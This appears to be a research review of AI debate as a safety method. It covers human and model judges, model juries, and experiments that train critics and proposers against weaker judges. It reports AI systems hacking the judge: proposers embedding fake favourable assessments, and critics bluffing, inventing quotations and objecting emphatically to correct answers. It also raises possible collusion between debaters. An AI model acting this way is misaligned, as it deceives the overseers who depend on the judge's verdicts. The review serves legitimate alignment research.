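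The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers worried that the models would not stay on their assigned sides. Developers train such models to be truthful, so the debater defending the false claim might drift until both were saying the same thing in different words. They therefore required each debater to argue in line with the broader belief behind its claim. The debater defending the research story had to maintain throughout that supersonic passenger travel had never worked.

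This rule prevents the quiet concessions that Khan and colleagues saw, but it may also make false claims easier to refute. In a printed example, one debater points out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and its opponent replies that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. Without the rule, the opponent could have admitted that Concorde flew and argued only about American policy, which would have been a subtler and probably more persuasive falsehood.

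Each person gave an answer before and after reading one exchange. The 92 who read a debate went from 41.3% right to 57.6%, a significant gain (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Nineteen switched to the right answer and 4 switched away from it. Random switching would have produced some of this gain, because the group started with more wrong answers than right ones, but it would have moved only about 13 or 14 of those 23 people to the right answer. Among the 80 people who talked to a consultant, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 away from it, yet their confidence rose by 16 points out of 100, compared with 10 points in debate.

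The direct comparison between the formats is weaker than it appears from these figures. After the exchange, accuracy was 57.6% with debate and 48.8% with consultancy, a difference of 9 points with a margin of error of about 15 points. An accuracy of 57.6% is also unimpressive. People who began with the mistaken broader belief improved the most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but they were still wrong more often than right. No outside experts checked the statements.

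People who were more confident in their verdicts were right more often. In a pool that combined these debates with those from the group experiments, people were right 61% of the time after reading a debate, but 74% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. A developer could keep the confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else.

After 89 other people had read about one claim, the team asked them about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is close to the other group's result but not significantly better than guessing. It is still unclear whether a debate corrects the broader belief as well as the single claim.

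The same debates did much less for models. The table shows judges that the researchers had not told what to believe.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No (p = 0.068) |
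| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Two other small open models also became less accurate, though not significantly. Consultancy also significantly reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a broader belief that was either true or false. This lowered their starting accuracy to around 50%, as intended. Debate then significantly raised accuracy for GPT-4o, by 7 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 10, but barely changed it for the other three commercial models. When Claude Sonnet 4 judges held a false belief, their accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

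It is doubtful whether these models had beliefs to correct. They were instructed to answer from an assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to the false claim may have been unpersuaded, or may have given more weight to the instruction to answer from its assigned perspective. Rahman and colleagues used similar instructions and got a different result. GPT-4o judges given a participant's background and opinions were right up to 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. This gain is hard to explain, because a persona adds no facts about COVID-19.

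### Do juries do better than one judge?

Carro and colleagues are among the first to test the juries that theorists have proposed as a protection against a judge's systematic errors. After the experiment, they put individual human verdicts on the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote. These groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both final scores were higher than those of any other format with human judges.

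Most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. In the three experiments the verdicts came from, individuals were right about 59% of the time after reading a debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority about 63% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. Voting therefore added about 4 percentage points, though this estimate is uncertain because there were only 72 groups.

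In another experiment, discussing a debate did not make people more accurate. They read the debate and then talked it over in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator encouraging everyone to take part. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. When a person deliberated with two language models, each assigned to one side, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not significant.

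The team built panels of three or seven model judges, giving a bare majority a true belief in half of the panels and a false one in the other half. A vote in such a panel tends to return whatever belief the researchers gave the majority, so its accuracy of about 54% is weak evidence of how a natural jury would perform. The deliberation results are more informative. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, while those in the majority did so 5% of the time.

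Minority judges sometimes gave way even when they were right. In panels of three copies of one model that didn't have to agree, minority judges with a true belief abandoned the right answer more often (26%) than those with a false belief adopted it (18%). This resembles the conformity that Zhu and colleagues found in much smaller models. In panels of seven that mixed models from different developers, the pattern reversed. Only 11% abandoned the right answer, while 28% adopted it, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped. Since personas alone did little for the teams that Ferreira and colleagues studied, the different models are the likelier cause. A developer who wants a jury of models to deliberate should at least avoid using only copies of one model.

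### Why did people gain when many models did not?

Part of the answer is how accurate the judges were before the debate. About 11% of the people who were right beforehand changed to the wrong answer, and about 35% of those who were wrong changed to the right one. A model judge that changed its answers at these rates but started with 85% of them right would lose about 9 points and gain about 5, ending at 81%, slightly above where Claude Sonnet 4 finished. At these rates, debate helps judges who start below about 77% and harms those who start above it. Claude Sonnet 4 may therefore have weighed the arguments about as well as people did, and lost accuracy because it started with more right answers.

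The calculation is rough, since the few questions a knowledgeable judge gets wrong are probably harder than average, and it doesn't explain every result. GPT-5.2 started at 85% and improved, so it must have been better than people at telling good arguments from bad. Gemma-3-4B started at 72% and should have gained a little, but it fell to chance. Like Gemma 7B in the 2024 experiments, it seems to have abandoned many correct answers because of the debaters' arguments.

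The judges also differed in what they knew. The people judging claims about supersonic aircraft were missing facts, and the debaters supplied them. Nobody had hidden a document, but the debaters had information the judges lacked, as they did in the QuALITY experiments, where the judges couldn't see the story. The study by Rahman and colleagues is even closer to those experiments because its debaters were given sources. Large models had probably seen the facts about Concorde in training, so a debate gave them little new information. Carro and colleagues favour this explanation, in which debate works best when it informs a judge and less well when it has to overturn a belief.

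The code and logic experiments don't fit that account so easily. The judges could see the whole problem, and the stronger ones still gained 8 to 11 points in accuracy. They lacked a step of reasoning that they could follow once someone pointed it out. So debate can help a judge who has all the facts, but only if the critic sees something the judge would have missed.

Those experiments also let the critic choose its position, so a judge who couldn't follow its reasons could still benefit from its verdict. Debaters with assigned sides don't provide one. For a judge who already knows most of the answers, an assigned debate mainly adds a persuasive case for the wrong answer. The critic's freedom to choose may be the largest difference between the experiments where model judges gained and those where they didn't, but the experiments also used different tasks, models and measures, so nobody can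 yet say how much of the difference in results it explains.

The baselines differ in the same way. Neither study with human judges included open consultancy or a critic that could agree. Both compared debate with each person's earlier answer and with a consultant who was wrong about half the time. Weaker models answered most of the questions correctly without help, so people might have scored above 57.6% by asking Claude Opus 4.5 for its own answer and accepting it.

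One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would choose questions that people and a model judge answer correctly equally often without help, perhaps 60% of the time. They would then give both the same material, with an assigned opponent in half of the cases and a critic free to agree in the other half, and tell some critics to mislead. If the model still gained less than people from the assigned debates, the cause would be how it reads arguments, not what it already knew. Responses to the misleading critics would show whether either kind of judge was checking the criticism or only believing it.

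## What do critics learn when they are trained to win?

Whether a judge checks criticism or only believes it matters more once training rewards the critic for being believed. In the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, each step went roughly as follows:

1. A model in the role of proposer reads a mathematics problem, reasons in private, and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
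2. The same model, now with the critic's prompt, reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, the judge, reads all of this and votes on whether the final answer is right. It votes eight times, because its verdicts vary.
4. The proposer earns *r*, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic earns 1 − *r*. Either can lose reward for breaking rules on length or format.
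5. Training makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. The judge is frozen, meaning that it never learns from the debates.

The software picks one turn at random and has the model write several versions of it to find out which responses to encourage. If it picks the critic's turn, the model writes several critiques of the same solution, and training makes the ones that lose the proposer the most votes more likely. About half of each batch trains the proposer and half trains the critic, but both halves adjust the same weights because one model plays both roles.

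Since the developer keeps only the proposer, what matters is how often its answers are right, and the judge's accuracy is a poor guide to that. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and a harsh judge accepts 40% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Only 51 of its 100 verdicts are correct, but it is eight times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, so training still favours right answers. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, likewise notes that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average. Conversely, if a judge is right 95% of the time but always accepts one kind of wrong answer, the proposer can learn to give that kind of answer.

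### Debaters that learned to quote

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael ran an earlier experiment, described in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, in which they trained a small Llama 3 model to debate the hidden-story questions from QuALITY. The debaters had assigned answers, so there was no proposer whose answers could improve, and the experiment could measure only the judge's performance.

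The model first imitated transcripts of earlier debates, then debated copies of itself. Training taught it to prefer whichever of two speeches for the same side left the judge more confident in that side. The team had retrained the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts because the ordinary version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

Training raised the debater's win rate from 31% to 67% against other versions from the same run, and judges who read its debates became 4 percentage points more accurate. A consultant trained similarly also became more persuasive, but its judges became no more accurate.

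The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself. The debater's methods also worked on a judge it had not trained against. Its win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 over the course of training, compared with 0.51 for the consultant, which had apparently learned what worked on one particular judge. There was little sign that the debater had learned to refute its opponent. When judges read speeches side by side from two consultants that had not seen each other's, they were right 75% of the time, compared with 77% in debate. Competition taught the debaters to supply evidence from a text the judge could not see, but this does not show what they would learn if the judge could see all of it.

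### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues tested this by training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. On problems held back from training, the judge answered about 67% correctly on its own. The model's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

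The team compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge saw only the solution. They used the known answers to measure accuracy. Only a single RLVR run also used them as the reward, and it gave a rough ceiling for the other methods.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-back problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution (RLAIF) | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique (debate) | 74.7% | 4 |
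| Known answers (RLVR) | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. With so few runs, the 2-point gain is plausible but not firmly established.

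What happened after the peak is more important. The team tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN count the right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN count the wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. In an invented example, 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of them and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.61. Later in training, it accepts 68 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. The proposer's average reward has risen from 0.72 to 0.92, but the MCC has fallen to 0.29.

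Without a critic, the reward kept rising during training while the judge's MCC fell, and the proposer's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. This would be valuable to a developer who has no answer key and so can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

Without an opponent, the proposer learned to include passages written to look like favourable assessments from the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such passages by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

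One of these solutions was to a problem about a boss who puts nine letters, in order, on top of a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary always types the top letter, and has typed the eighth by lunch. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Any combination of the first seven letters may still be in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. The proposer gave this as its answer because it assumed that the ninth letter would arrive right after lunch and be typed first. But the secretary may have typed that letter before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for the ninth, and adding these up over all the combinations gives 704. The judge checked the argument, made the same assumption and accepted 128.

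With a critic, the proposer did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts. In one exchange printed in the paper, the answer depended on a cubic equation having three positive solutions. The proposer used a test that every such equation passes but that some other equations also pass, and it took its answer from the borderline case. The critic replied, in under 100 words, that the equation has only one real solution in this case, so the proposer's minimum can't be reached. The critic was right, and the judge rejected the answer.

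Part of debate's advantage may come from slower learning. To keep training stable, the team moved the weights only a quarter as far at each step as in the baseline, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. A proposer that changes slowly also takes longer to learn to fool the judge, so a comparison after the same number of steps somewhat favours debate. However, the team also tried two methods that changed only what the judge reads, showing it two solutions to choose between and making the proposer write in short numbered steps, and both did worse than the baseline.

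A steady win rate doesn't show that the players have stopped improving, since both may be improving at the same pace. The team therefore matched proposers against critics from nearby stages of training. The critic seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training, and the proposer after about 40%. This is only weak evidence of the equilibrium that Buhl and colleagues' safety case requires, because there may have been better strategies that neither player was finding.

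### Another round for a weaker judge

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem alone. With this judge, a critique improved both the judge's reliability and the proposer's accuracy, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer improved both further. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge nearly matched the normal judge's accuracy with a critique alone. In preliminary runs, the normal judge gained nothing from the rebuttal.

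This gives some support to the theory that further rounds help a judge, which experiments at answering time had mostly failed to confirm. The result is odd, though, because the debates got worse. Facing the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and the proposer's rebuttals became accusatory in turn. The judge nevertheless paid more attention to the mathematics when it read both sides, perhaps because even a heated dispute over one step showed it where to look.

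It is also unclear how much the gap between proposer and judge matters in itself. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained much smaller models without a critic and found that better judges were fooled less deeply, but could not separate the effect of judge quality from that of the gap.

### Why the honest broker turned hostile

Kenton and colleagues gave the critic one of two prompts. The first told it to act as an "honest broker" with a duty to the truth, confirming correct solutions and raising only errors that changed the answer. The second told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution and never suggest that the solution was right. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when both prompts produced the same behaviour.

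The prompt shaped how the critic behaved at first, but the reward determined which behaviour became more common, and it favoured objecting even to correct solutions. If the critic confirms a correct solution, all eight votes probably go to the proposer and the critic gets no reward. If it instead complains that the problem doesn't say whether the numbers are real or complex, it may win one of the eight votes, for a reward of 0.125. Complaints like this rarely won a majority, but over many problems even a small reward is enough to make objecting more likely than confirming.

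The same thing happened when the team told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers. It obeyed at first, then learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because correct solutions won more votes. But the critic, when told to mislead the weakened judge, kept inventing errors throughout training because training rewarded this.

A critic that starts out free to agree can therefore end up always objecting, without any change to its prompt. The judge's instructions allowed for this with a warning that the critic's job was to find flaws even in correct solutions.

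Kenton and colleagues also tried basing a critic's reward on the correct answers, which requires knowing them. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have tended not to change its verdict.

### Word limits and other restraints

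These results depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge tended to accept longer criticism. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. If a judge accepts 2% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, the proposer is rarely rewarded either way, so training gives it little incentive to solve the problem.

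The team tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the number of extra words. The critic's private reasoning had no length limit. The three limits led to similar accuracy, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

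A word limit restricts honest critics too. Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, and a proposer trained against short critiques is under little pressure to avoid those errors. Training under the limit also leaves out problems that need long arguments, such as the physics questions that worried Barnes and Christiano.

Harsh criticism can be a problem even when it isn't long. Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a Qwen model on easier mathematics problems. The proposals became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn them in strong, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones. As with the harsh judge described earlier, accuracy can improve while the judge rejects more correct answers, as long as wrong answers fare even worse.

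That result comes from a single random seed, so another run might have gone differently. Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues cut its private reasoning short. Easy problems may also have encouraged bluffing, since a critic facing mostly correct proposals has few real errors to find.

Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, and having both sides make their final statements at the same time so that the critic doesn't get the last word. The penalty would work well where the proposer can point to something the judge can check, such as a line the critic misquoted. Otherwise, the same judge who was misled by an objection has to decide whether it is spurious. Kenton and colleagues tried a milder change, allowing the debate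 to end in a draw, but in preliminary runs this did no better than training without a critic.

### Rewarding only confirmed errors

Checking each objection would keep a critic from being rewarded for false ones. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that earns a reward only when an outside check confirms the error it names. For instance, a writer model produces a short biography, and the critic picks out one statement as false. Software then compares that statement with Wikipedia. If the statement is false, the critic earns 1 and the writer 0; otherwise the scores are reversed. When the task is to write a program, the critic proposes a test meant to make the program fail.

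For an 8-billion-parameter model writing eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A rival method that checked every statement reached 86.7% but needed 5.7 times as many checks. Training against a fixed reward model, with no outside checks, reached only 72.3%. The gains in programming were smaller, with the average benchmark score rising from 50.8 to 53.2 for one model and from 55.1 to 56.6 for another.

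Wu and colleagues also tested whether the critic has to keep learning. The table gives the average number of facts per biography for a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Critic stays fixed | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic learns too | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Random verdicts replace the checks | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

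The fixed critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts, but only because the model wrote less. With a critic that kept learning, biographies contained 3.8 more correct facts and 1.1 more false ones. Wu and colleagues reasonably prefer the second result, although a reader who cares mostly about avoiding errors might not. The benefit disappeared when random verdicts replaced the checks, so the critic was useful only because the checks were reliable.

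In programming, the fixed critic's tests exposed real errors 42.3% of the time at first and 33.9% after three rounds, as the programmer model learned what the critic tested for. The critic that kept learning stayed above 39%. But the final models differed by only two tasks on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, scoring 92.1% and 93.3%.

RLAC doesn't reward the critic for being persuasive, so the critic gains nothing from emphasis. But the method needs a way to check individual objections, and debate is meant for cases where the judge can often rely only on the argument. A developer could combine the two by checking the objections that can be checked and leaving the rest to a judge.

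### Does the critic need training at all?

Kenton and colleagues made a few preliminary runs in which the critic was an outside model that didn't learn during training. These runs did no better than training without a critic, and the team concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. If so, using an outside critic for more independence won't help unless that critic also learns.

Dewi Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment reached nearly the opposite result in 2026, using best-of-N selection as a cheap substitute for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker judge read each exchange and estimated the probability that the solution was right. The team then simulated a better critic by favouring critiques that lowered this probability, and a better proposer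 by favouring solutions that kept it high.

If a pool of *N* responses is ranked from worst (1) to best (*N*), the chance that best-of-*n* keeps the one ranked *k* is:

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% if the choice were random. Raising *n* therefore acts like further training, and the team could raise it separately for the proposer and the critic.

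The experiment used 28 questions, covering programming, ARC-AGI puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. On programming questions, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, a small-scale case of judge hacking. Adding a critic reversed this effect. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Giving the proposer as much extra thinking as the debate used worked less well than debate on programming and puzzles, but better on the proofs.

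Strengthening the critic made no significant difference on any of the three. Gould and colleagues call this inconclusive, since noise could easily hide a modest benefit. On five of the ten programming questions, selection favoured critics that found an input on which the program failed. On one question no critic could find such an input, and selection reduced accuracy.

One printed example casts some doubt even on the successes. A program was meant to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network, but the proposer had guessed the formula from a single sample. Both a weak critique and a strong one tested the formula on a network with a centre and two end points, where it gives 6. The weak critique's own calculation also gave 6, which left the judge 59% confident in the program. The strong critique's calculation gave 4, and the judge's confidence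 fell to zero.

The right answer is 5. The first step reaches one end, and from there it takes four more steps on average to reach the other. So the formula does fail, but both critiques miscalculated, and selection favoured the one whose mistake happened to contradict the program. If the program had correctly given 5, the same false claim that the answer was 4 might have been just as convincing.

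The two teams' results may be compatible. Best-of-N handles each question separately, so a proposer can't learn a habit that fools the same critic on every question. A proposer can learn one during training, and the fixed critic in RLAC became less effective as its opponent adapted. A fixed critic may therefore be good enough for light optimisation but fail under longer training. That doesn't fully explain why Kenton and colleagues' outside critics gave no advantage, though those runs were only preliminary. The critics in Arcadia's experiment also had no private reasoning, so they often raised several false objections before finding a real one, which may have made the judge distrust them.

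### A defence attorney who may lie

Some evidence supports Kenton and colleagues' view that the critic, like a defence attorney, may say false things as long as the proposer's answers end up right. When the team told both players to mislead the weakened judge, the critic kept fabricating errors, yet the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the proposals also improved while the critic was bluffing.

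False objections do limited harm if they hurt right and wrong answers equally. Suppose a judge would accept 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and the critic's false objections lower both figures by 40 points. Right answers still have a 30-point advantage. False objections do more harm when they push both figures close to zero, or when a correct answer is harder to defend than a wrong one. A proposer might then learn to give answers that are easy to defend, which are usually correct in contest mathematics but may only be cautious in a research proposal.

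In their own transcripts, Kenton and colleagues found that critics pointed out specific mistakes but also used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge had to rule against the proposer. The team calls this judge hacking and admits that it doesn't inspire confidence. It sees one advantage in letting the critic tailor its attack to a solution it has already read, because a solution then has to be very convincing to survive.

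Critics may learn emphasis more easily than insight. A critic can use an emphatic tone against any solution, but it has to understand a particular proof to find the error in it. Kenton and colleagues found that the gap between rewards on training problems and on held-out problems was much smaller when the rewards came from a judge than when they came from known answers. They infer that what a model learns about persuading a judge transfers to new problems more easily than what it learns about mathematics. When they used only a fifth of the training problems, the baseline hacked the judge sooner. If this applies to critics as well, they will tend to learn tricks of presentation first, and will learn to find real errors only where the tricks stop working.

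Unlike an attorney and a witness, who are different people, the critic and the proposer share weights, so a developer who discards the critic's arguments still deploys the model that learned to make them. The team uses debate mainly because rewarding bad behaviour in training might make a model behave badly more generally. That reasoning should also apply to a critic rewarded for bluffing. The proposer showed no sign of such an effect in these experiments, but the team measured only mathematics. Separate weights would reduce the risk but double the memory that training needs.

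The defence-attorney view also assumes that both players are trying to win, since debaters that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge.

Mathematics probably suits the critic better than most subjects, because a judge can often check an objection by redoing a step. But the judge had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning. After the critic exposed a faulty step, the judge might still have to solve the problem to find out whether the answer was wrong, which is harder than confirming the fault. In subjects without an answer key, a sound objection may be much harder to tell from a merely emphatic one. The team hopes to study such subjects by training with small models and using the verdicts of a stronger judge, which takes no part in the training, in place of an answer key. This would reveal tricks that the stronger judge can detect, but not those that fool both judges.
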